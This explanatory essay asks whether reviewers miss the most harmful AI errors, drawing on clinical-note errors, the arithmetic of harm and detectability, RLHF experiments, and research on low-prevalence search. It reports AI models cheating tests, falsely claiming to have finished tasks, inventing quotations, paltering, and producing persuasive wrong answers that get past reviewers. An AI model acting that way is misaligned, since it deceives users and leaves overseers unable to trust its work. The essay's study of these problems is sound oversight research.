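# Are the most harmful AI errors the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch?

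## What it means for harm and detectability to be linked

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Doctors read AI-drafted consultation notes, lawyers check AI-written filings against the case law, and researchers look over experiments that AI agents have run. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a safeguard that many fields now regard as critical and perhaps final.

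Reviewers miss some errors, and how much this matters depends on which ones they miss. A reviewer who misses a third of all errors is still useful if that third is clumsy wording. If it includes most of the wrong diagnoses, the reviewer offers little protection while seeming to offer a lot.

A case from London illustrates most of the problem. A healthy man in his mid-twenties who had never had diabetes received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the invitation presumably came from a summary in his medical record, written by Annie, an AI tool that helps family doctors' practices process incoming documents. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left this out and recorded chest pain, probable angina from coronary artery disease, type 2 diabetes, and a list of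 drugs with doses. It gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital" and its address as Care Road in "Health City". A member of staff who checked such summaries spotted the mistake and began to correct it. According to a representative of the National Health Service (NHS), this person was then distracted and saved the original version. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test the day after the letter was opened.

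### The terms

*Severity*, or *potential harm*, is the damage an error would do if nobody caught it. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) used almost the same definition in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. They asked physicians at a Californian hospital system to grade the errors in 356 AI-drafted notes from 0 to 5, according to what each error could do to the patient if it stayed in the note. Reporting an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram scored 2, and wrongly stating that the patient had diabetes scored 4, so the London summary would have ranked near the top. The physicians found 142 errors, of which 49 had the lowest harmful grade and 7 the highest.

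*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, uses "severity" more loosely, for a scale that runs from subtle to blatant inserted errors. Most of the systems caught more errors towards the blatant end. But this scale mixes how much is wrong with how easy it is to see, so using it to test whether severe errors are easier to catch partly assumes the answer.

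*Detectability* is the probability that a given reviewer, with given time and evidence, catches a given error. It depends on the conditions of review as well as the error, and can differ sharply between two errors of similar severity. Anyone who reads an address in Health City should notice that something is wrong. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case in which an AI note-taking tool dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination", and a patient heard that they had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. That is a false diagnosis too, but nothing about the sentence looks odd, so a reviewer would need the test result and a reason to look at it.

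Lawyers and doctors often sort errors into *commission*, stating or doing something wrong, and *omission*, leaving out something that matters. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, distinguishes the two by how easily a reviewer can detect them. A reviewer can look up a fabricated citation, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. This argument is persuasive but does not hold everywhere. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues that used *planted errors*, which researchers insert deliberately to measure how many a reviewer finds. Physicians in the experiment caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors.

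Time matters because a reviewer can miss an error by never looking at it. One experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) separates this from looking at an error and not recognizing it, although the reviewer was an AI model and the results may not apply to people. The model checked drafts against company statements, and each line it looked up took a stated number of minutes. It fixed the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it opened a line that exposed it, and missed errors when it had not opened the lines that would have exposed them.

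The *catch rate* is the share of existing errors that a reviewer finds, and the *miss rate* is the share the reviewer doesn't find. Neither rate accounts for errors that are found but not fixed, as happened in London.

A *false alarm* is a correct output that a reviewer marks as wrong. Catch rates mean little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Fox and colleagues built two automated checkers that look for missing facts in clinical notes. One detected 36.9% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the notes without one. The other detected 24.6% and raised false alarms on 2.7%. Which is better depends on how much trouble false alarms cause the clinic.

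*Prevalence* is the share of reviewed items that contain an error of the kind sought. Among the notes that Taylor and colleagues studied, 18% had an omission and 5.3% had an error of grade 4 or 5. Experiments often use a prevalence very different from what reviewers see at work. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, discussed a trial of software that helps specialists find breast cancer on X-ray films. Fewer than 1% of the women in the screening programme had cancer, but the trial used a much higher proportion to keep it reasonably short. Strigini and colleagues warned that this could well change how the specialists performed.

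### Potential harm and realised harm

The potential harm of the London summary was large. A false record of heart disease and diabetes could have led a doctor to prescribe drugs the man did not need, or to misread his symptoms in an emergency. The *realised harm*, the damage actually done, was that he worried for an evening and received an invitation he did not need.

An error that a reviewer catches and corrects does almost no damage, however serious it could have been. Any list of AI errors that hurt people is therefore a list of errors that got past review, even if reviewers are superb at stopping the serious ones. This means we can't use such a list to judge whether serious errors are harder to catch. For example, if a reviewer catches 99 out of 100 wrong diagnoses but only half of the spelling mistakes, the patient who is harmed will still be the one whose wrong diagnosis was missed.

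This limits what we can learn from incident collections. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit record of harms and near misses, holds more than 1,200 entries, and Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used it to study failures of human oversight, among other things. In one of her cases, software meant to detect stand-in test-takers flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government then cancelled thousands of visas. So human review can fail on a large scale with grave results. We can't learn from this case how often reviewers elsewhere stopped an equally grave error, because errors corrected in review seldom become news. Hoffmann notes that the database depends on journalism and over-represents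 incidents that attract attention.

Patients' reports have a similar gap. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes accounts from patients who found errors that a health professional had missed in AI-written notes, including a misdiagnosis. These accounts cover only errors that patients could recognise, so they leave out errors that professionals caught and errors that nobody has noticed yet.

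The substantive question is whether, among all the errors in a body of AI output, reviewers miss a larger share of the potentially more harmful ones. Potential harm means the damage an error would do, judged without knowing what became of it.

### The arithmetic

A short formula gives "linked" an exact meaning:

**harm that gets through = N × (average harm × average miss rate + covariance of harm and miss rate)**

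N is the number of errors. Average harm is the mean potential harm per error, and average miss rate is the mean probability that an error is missed. Their product is the harm per error that would get past reviewers if severity were unrelated to detectability. The covariance corrects for any relationship between severity and detectability. It is the average, over all errors, of the product of two differences: the error's harm minus the average harm, and its miss rate minus the average miss rate. It is positive when reviewers tend to miss the more harmful errors more often, negative when they tend to miss them less often, and zero when there is neither tendency.

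This follows from algebra alone. Each error contributes, on average, its harm times its probability of getting through, and the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance. Strigini and colleagues used the same algebra for the probability that cancer-detection software and a human reader both overlook the signs of a tumour. This equals the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when films that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for the reader. They were unsure how feasible it would be to estimate that covariance. The covariance with harm is somewhat easier to estimate, since it is enough to know the average miss rate at each level of severity.

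Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors. Of these, 990 are minor, with a harm of 1 each, and 10 are severe, with a harm of 100 each. Total potential harm is 1,990, and the ten severe errors account for just over half of it. Reviewers miss 30% of the minor errors. The table shows what happens when they miss 10%, 30% or 70% of the severe ones.

| Severe errors missed | Ordinary catch rate | Harm through if there were no link | Change due to covariance | Harm that gets through | Share of harm stopped |
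|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.2% | 593 | −196 | 397 | 80% |
| 30% | 70.0% | 597 | 0 | 597 | 70% |
| 70% | 69.6% | 605 | +392 | 997 | 50% |

The last column is the *harm-weighted catch rate*, the share of total potential harm that review stops. It falls from 80% to 50% while the ordinary catch rate changes by 0.6 percentage points. Chance alone would shift a catch rate measured on a thousand errors by more than that. A hospital or software company that tracked only the ordinary rate could not tell which row it was in.

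The link can matter even when the correlation is weak. In the bottom row, the correlation between an error's harm and whether the reviewer missed it is only about 0.09, which many researchers would dismiss, but it adds two thirds to the harm that gets through because a few errors account for so much of the harm. Real distributions may be more or less lopsided than this one, depending on how steeply harm rises with each grade of severity. If harm equals the grade, the grade 4 and 5 errors that Taylor and colleagues recorded account for about 31% of the total harm; if each grade is ten times as harmful as the one below, they account for about 96%.

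A link also matters less when reviewers miss most errors, minor or severe. If they miss 90% of the minor errors and every severe one, the covariance is positive, but it adds only about 98 units of harm to the roughly 1,793 that would have got through without it.

Safety engineers have a related tool that scores one failure at a time. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a study of how tissue samples travel from the operating theatre to the laboratory, a hospital team rated each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three ratings. A failure that is both severe and hard to detect gets a high score, which helps a team decide what to fix. The covariance measures whether severe failures in general tend to be harder to detect, which the score for any one failure can't show.

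The formula ignores false alarms, so a reviewer could reduce the harm that gets through to zero by rejecting everything. It also adds up harm error by error, so it misses harm that comes from how results are combined. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten AI-written papers that each offer evidence that a new AI system is safe. If all ten rest on the same assumption, a reader who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even if no single paper contains a mistake.

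### Which errors

The correlation between harm and detectability can differ, even in sign, between all the errors a system makes and the errors that remain after training, automatic checks and earlier review.

Human review can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The errors left for the next reader are far fewer, and probably unusual. In the top row of the table, one of ten severe errors survives review. It is probably the hardest of the ten to see, so a second reviewer may well miss it too.

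Studies sample different sets of errors. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians about raw drafts and could count only the errors those physicians noticed, so their figures describe severity but give no miss rate. Experiments with planted errors give a miss rate, but the researchers choose those errors, which may not resemble either a system's raw mistakes or the ones that get past reviewers.

### Four views

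One view is that training and correction remove the errors people can see and leave the hidden ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training pushes AI agents that do safety research towards work that human judges approve of, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If this is right, the miss rate among surviving errors should climb with each round of training or checking. The covariance between harm and miss rate would become positive only if people also removed visible serious errors more thoroughly than visible trivial ones. If errors became harder to catch by the same amount at every level of harm, the average miss rate would rise but the covariance would stay at zero.

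Another view is that reviewers miss serious errors more often because those errors are rarer. If so, harm and the chance of being missed would have a positive covariance in ordinary work. Reviewers would also miss equally rare trivial errors just as often, and the gap in miss rates would shrink if serious errors became common.

Others hold that serious errors are easier to notice, because a big mistake conflicts with more of what the reviewer knows and people look harder when the stakes are high. If so, the covariance between an error's harm and its chance of being missed is negative, at least before the output is filtered, and review stops a larger share of the harm than of the errors.

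The most pessimistic view of reviewers in general is that they are bad at catching errors of every kind. If so, the average miss rate would be high and the covariance between harm and detectability would be near zero. The ordinary catch rate would then accurately reflect how much harm review stops, but it would be low.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Serious errors could be easy to notice in a raw draft but hard to notice among the errors that remain after three rounds of checking, and their rarity could make reviewers worse at noticing them in either case. An experiment that finds a negative covariance in raw drafts counts against the view about rarity more than the view about training and correction, because the latter is about errors that the experiment didn't sample.

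## The view that training and correction leave hidden errors behind

Checking removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think training does much the same before any reviewer sees the output.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan for making future, far more capable AI systems safe. AI agents would gradually take over alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and each generation of agents would help judge whether the next one is safe. This would produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming, the assessment could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

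### How training could hide errors

Developers train many AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. This makes mistakes rarer when raters notice them and give lower ratings, but it does nothing to discourage mistakes that raters overlook, because they rate those outputs as highly as correct ones.

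Training can add hidden errors as well as remove visible ones. Raters may score a confident wrong answer higher than an honest "I don't know", and a wrong answer with a tidy argument higher than one with a muddled argument. If so, the model learns to produce more of the errors that raters overlook. Training can then increase the harm in the output, which it couldn't do if it only removed visible errors.

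How far either process goes depends on how well people can judge the work. Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, and *fuzzy* if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one. Training on these tasks rewards the answers people approve of, even when those answers are wrong.

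Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also write to win approval, but they think training pushes AI agents much harder in that direction. They also concede that many errors in current models are fairly easy to catch, as their examples of bad behaviour illustrate. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misbehave on hard tasks, but the developers could publish them only because they had caught the misbehaviour.

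### Other reasons why reviewers might miss more

Some AI mistakes are unlike any that reviewers have learned to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues think a human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may never think to check the file name. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, noted that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, make more when tired, and often admit that they are unsure. Casinos rotate their dealers and surgical teams count their instruments because of habits like these. They argued that language models' mistakes fall more evenly across topics and come with full confidence. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) likewise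 describes it as distinctly unlike a human to do badly on tasks people find easy and well on tasks they find hard. A reviewer who spends most of the time on difficult passages could easily miss a blunder in a simple one.

But strangeness can also make an error easier to catch. Schneier and Sanders's own example, a model proposing that cabbages eat goats, is a mistake any reviewer would notice, and the hospital in "Health City" was nearly as obvious. An unfamiliar mistake is hard to catch only if it is somewhere reviewers don't look or if recognising it takes knowledge they lack.

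AI systems also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Copies of one agent share everything they learned in training, and even models from different companies share much of it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. The overlap may not shrink as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common. A second model's agreement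 is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems.

Correlation doesn't make any single error harder to notice, though. A reviewer can correct a shared mistake everywhere after finding it once, but will otherwise miss every instance. Errors are therefore missed in groups, even if the average number missed stays the same.

It is also unclear how consistent AI errors will be on long tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error came from variation between attempts and the less from mistakes that recurred every time. Developers can catch inconsistent errors by running a task several times and comparing the results. This check also misses some errors, because it does not expose a mistake that the model makes on every attempt.

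Volume is a simpler problem. Agents can write research faster than people can read it, so there are more errors in total, and reviewers who hurry to keep up will miss a larger share. But hurried reviewers should miss trivial and serious errors alike, unless they skip the parts where serious errors are more likely.

Human reviewers may be unable to evaluate some arguments. The case that a superhuman system is safe might rest on concepts that no person has, or on patterns that an AI system learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers would have almost no chance of catching an error in such an argument, whether the error was harmless or fatal.

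### Why a missed error could be catastrophic

In most fields, people eventually find the mistakes they missed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to abandon it. The mistake did little harm beyond wasted effort.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction. Nobody can safely test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to judge it from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. If their judgement is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The mistake could also spread, because the misjudged agent would help to assess its successor. An agent might also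 invent a subtly flawed measure of alignment, and every later study that relied on the measure would inherit the flaw.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about part of this work. He argues that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a pretty good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues would probably reply that even a routine experiment involves fuzzy choices, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous result. Both could be right, since people may judge individual experiments well and still misjudge what the experiments show together.

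The argument about feedback explains why a missed error in a safety assessment could do enormous damage. It doesn't show that reviewers miss dangerous errors more often than harmless ones, since a missed error may just as well be a wrong date in a footnote. At most, it suggests that the kinds of work that are hardest to check may also have the highest stakes.

### From hidden errors to harmful ones

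Suppose some AI output contains 200 severe errors and 200 minor ones, and half of each group are visible and half hidden. Harm and visibility are therefore unrelated at the start. Reviewers notice 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones.

If reviewers fix every error they notice, they leave 10 visible and 90 hidden errors among the severe ones, and the same numbers among the minor ones. The remaining errors are much harder to see than the original ones, but the severe ones are no harder to see than the minor ones. The argument about approval therefore doesn't show by itself that the most harmful errors are the hardest to catch.

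This leaves out that people don't treat all the errors they notice alike. Suppose reviewers fix every severe error they notice but only a third of the minor ones, because time is short and clumsy wording seldom matters.

| Class of error | At the start | Noticed | Fixed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, visible | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Severe, hidden | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Minor, visible | 100 | 90 | 30 | 70 |
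| Minor, hidden | 100 | 10 | about 3 | about 97 |

Now 90% of the remaining severe errors are hidden, compared with 58% of the remaining minor ones. A second reviewer with the same abilities would miss about 82% of these severe errors and 56% of the minor ones. By sensibly concentrating on the most harmful errors, the first reviewers created a link between harm and invisibility that did not exist before.

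The work was still worth doing. It halved the number of severe errors, from 200 to 100, and reduced their share of the total from 50% to 38%. So the average remaining error is less harmful than before, even though the harmful ones are now harder to find.

The same thing could happen in training if raters penalize dangerous mistakes heavily and awkward sentences only slightly. But the effect could reverse if reviewers correct minor errors more often than severe ones. A typo takes a second to fix, while a flaw in an experiment's design may take weeks, so a reviewer in a hurry might fix the typo and leave the flaw. If reviewers fixed every minor error they noticed but only a third of the severe ones, the remaining minor errors would be harder to notice than the remaining severe ones.

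### Experiments on training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an often-cited paper, tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. The experiment used two models that are tiny by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

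Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One imitated people's verdicts on similar answers, and the other learned from public votes on a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. They did this to mimic human checking, since reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

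They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. For the questions, 35 reviewers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The table gives the miss rates on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
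|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's verdicts | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so the extra approval went largely to wrong answers. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain it. The later arguments contradicted themselves less and made better use of quotations, some of them invented. The later programs were harder to read but often passed every test a reviewer wrote. In one case, the later program passed all of the reviewer's tests and the earlier one failed the first, but on the full set of tests the later program passed only 26.8% and the earlier one 58.3%.

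This looks like strong support for Bowkis and colleagues, and it goes beyond removing visible errors, because the trained models' wrong answers were more convincing than before. But it only concerns how hard errors are to catch, because Wen and colleagues counted every wrong answer equally and did not grade them by harm.

The experiment has also drawn criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that the question-answering model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. In 86 to 88% of cases, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models never saw the passage at all. Under these conditions, training could only teach the model to sound right.

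Chandna and colleagues repaired the public-vote setup, one of the three. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain seems to have come from giving the models the full text. They also found that the programming setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

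*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's group. They say popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges with no time to read a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice. They don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions.

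The critique is convincing about ordinary training, in which developers would try to give a model the text it needs to answer questions, and the figures in the table probably exaggerate the effect there. It doesn't settle whether training makes the remaining errors harder to catch, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human review. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more persuasive in the other 28%. Chandna and colleagues also treat the raters' inability to check answers against the facts as a defect of the experiment, but Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to be in a similar position on the hardest research tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about those tasks than about everyday ones.

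Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from existing families, ranging from early versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4, on arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and reworking texts. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or *avoidant* (a refusal or a reply that didn't answer the question). Models that were larger, or had more training to follow instructions, were right more often and avoided far fewer questions, but they gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models would have avoided. Anyone can see that a question hasn't been answered, so training had replaced some visible failures with hidden ones.

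In a second study, people judged whether the models' answers were right. They accepted wrong answers too often at almost every level of difficulty, except on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which take little effort to check. People knew which questions were hard, but this didn't make them reject more answers.

The study does not rank errors by harm, and most of its participants were not experts. The models it tested are now old, and Zhou and colleagues left out systems with tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, which current systems use. They later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes, and those models are now old too.

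Research on AI shopping assistants comes closer to measuring harm. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to advise customers who could see prices but not product features. When the training rewarded customers' satisfaction immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the real value of their purchases fell. Another language model played the customers during training, but the researchers then tested the assistants with 200 people. At first, people rated the assistant trained on immediate satisfaction 3.74 out of 5, and a second assistant, trained on ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, 3.69. Once they learned whether the product met their needs, their rating of the first assistant fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The share who regretted their choice was 64% with the first assistant and 23% with the second.

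In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), largely the same group examined which kinds of misleading statement caused the harm. After approval training, a model with no information about whether a product had a feature claimed that it did 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. *Paltering* also became more common and more harmful. It means misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. On a scale from −1 for the worst purchase to 1 for the best, paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after it. The drop associated with unsupported claims hardly changed.

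This is the closest thing to evidence that training makes the subtle errors more harmful, but it measures realised harm. Paltering may have harmed buyers more because the omitted facts mattered more, which would mean that potential harm had risen. Or the buyers, probably simulated by a language model here too, may have seen through it less often, which would mean only that it had become harder to detect. We can't tell which from the loss figures.

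### Fewer errors and automatic checks

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that training also removes errors, perhaps enough to make up for the remaining ones being harder to catch. A rough calculation shows this is possible. In the repaired experiment, wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. If the miss rate had meanwhile risen as much as it did in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, reviewers would have accepted wrong answers to about 24% of the questions before training and 20% after. Training would have led reviewers to accept more wrong answers only if the miss rate had risen above 85%. In the original experiment, accuracy did not change, so the same rise in the miss rate meant that reviewers accepted about 50% more wrong answers.

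So the reply holds only where raters have the evidence they need to reward correct work. It is also weaker when output grows quickly. An agent that makes half as many errors per page but writes ten times as many pages makes five times as many errors in total, and reviewers may get worse at spotting errors as those errors become rarer. A lower error rate also helps little if a single undetected mistake in a safety assessment is enough to cause a disaster.

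Another reply is that much training no longer depends on human approval. When tests determine the reward, making a failing program look good doesn't increase it. Wen and colleagues have evidence for this. When they rewarded correct answers to the questions and programs that passed all the tests (34 per problem on average), accuracy rose and the miss rate went up much less than it had under the flawed rewards. The answering model's arguments became less persuasive, since the training didn't reward persuasion, and reviewers more often said they were unsure.

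However, the flawed reward for programs was also an automatic check. It consisted of two easy tests, and it produced programs that fooled people. Training against a check that doesn't cover everything people care about leaves the errors that the check misses. If human reviewers would see those errors, review still works well, and may even work better than before. The two easy tests were a bad case because they agreed with reviewers' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as reviewers agreed with each other (0.63), so whatever got past the tests was likely to get past the reviewers too.

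The argument therefore doesn't hold for well-defined tasks with thorough automatic tests, and it is weaker where machines and people overlook different things. Automatic checks don't help with judgements that nobody knows how to score. Showing raters the outcome, as the shopping study did, helps when the outcome arrives soon or is easy to simulate. A customer can find out in a day whether the television has the right resolution, but developers can't safely wait for the outcome to learn whether a safety assessment was right.

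Bowkis and colleagues describe two approaches, both of which they consider unsolved. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, or they could break a hard judgement into parts that people can check one at a time. With the first approach, developers could confirm that the skill had carried over only if someone could already judge the hard task. With the second, some of the parts would still call for judgement, and the uncertainties in their answers would be related in ways that current methods for combining the answers can't handle.

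## The view that rare errors are missed because they are rare

Serious errors could be hard to catch simply because they are rare. Someone who checks AI-written notes all day gets plenty of practice at spotting wrong dates and clumsy sentences, but may go months without seeing an invented diagnosis. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, a pattern they call the *low-prevalence effect*. If serious errors are rarer than minor ones, reviewers should therefore miss a larger share of them.

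The evidence that people miss rare things is strong, at least when they search pictures. It is less clear that serious AI errors are rare in the way that leads people to miss them, or that reviewers would be as careless about a rare error that could kill someone as about one that couldn't.

### Are serious errors rarer?

The most harmful AI errors often seem to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, as in the AI-drafted notes that Taylor and colleagues studied. Airport screeners face a similar situation. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) point out in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* that screeners come across bottles of liquid fairly often and weapons hardly ever.

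But serious errors are not necessarily rarer than minor ones. An AI system that misreads a unit of measurement could put the same dangerous dose into every prescription it drafts. And if the physicians who graded those notes missed a larger share of the serious errors than of the minor ones, serious errors would look rarer than they were.

A doctor who reads an AI-drafted note is looking for errors of every kind, and those aren't rare overall, even if grave ones are. If people's alertness depended only on how often they found any error, frequent small errors would keep them alert for grave ones. The argument therefore works only if people neglect the rarer kind of error when they search for several kinds at once.

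### Experiments on rare targets

Much of this research goes back to a 2005 paper in *Nature* by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner. Untrained people looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Half the pictures contained a tool in one condition, and very few did in the other (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that misses rose from 7% to 30% as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, though Wolfe's review gives the lower prevalence as 2%. False alarms became less common.

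These were amateurs looking for things that didn't matter, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested specialists at work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Only about 0.3% of the women in the screening programme had cancer, and the extra cases raised the share to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, so half the cases they saw had cancer.

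The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. In the session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The tumours were therefore visible to someone looking for them. The effect didn't seem to depend on the type or size of the tumour, although 15 missed cancers are too few to say much about that.

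The clinic and the session differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the clinic means calling a woman back for more tests, which frightens her and uses up appointments. A false alarm in the session had no such consequences, so the radiologists may have been readier to flag cases there whatever the prevalence. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for what they believe are real patients, but their argument leaves out this difference. They say they couldn't run a cleaner comparison because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of healthy mammograms.

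Mitroff and Biggs examined much rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013). They used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players search simulated X-rays of bags for 78 kinds of banned item, from water bottles to dynamite. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science (APS), players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The detection rate closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

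Players of a phone game have little reason to be careful, and they may never have learned what the rarest items look like, so inexperience could explain some of the effect. But a reviewer of AI output would also be inexperienced with an error that turns up once a year, so this objection matters less here than it would in a study of eyesight.

The game's players were looking for common and rare items at the same time. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of mixed search under tighter control in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. People watched for two letters at once, one appearing 10% of the time and the other 40%, and they detected the rarer letter less often. So frequent small errors may not keep a reviewer alert for rare large ones.

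People seem even more likely to miss rare targets when the targets are loosely defined. In one experiment from *How did I miss that?*, a study modelled on the unexpected findings that radiologists overlook, 12 people searched for specific objects and for broader categories of object. When the two were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific targets and 23% of the categorical ones. When only a fifth of the targets were categorical, they missed 5% and 37.5%. Errors that could hurt a patient are likewise both rare and a broad category, whereas a reviewer knows what a misspelled name looks like.

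### Why people miss rare things

*Signal detection theory*, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, measures people's ability to detect a target separately from their willingness to report one. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how different targets and non-targets seem to the observer. The *criterion* is how suspicious something has to look before the observer reports it. At the same sensitivity, an observer with a stricter criterion misses more targets and raises fewer false alarms.

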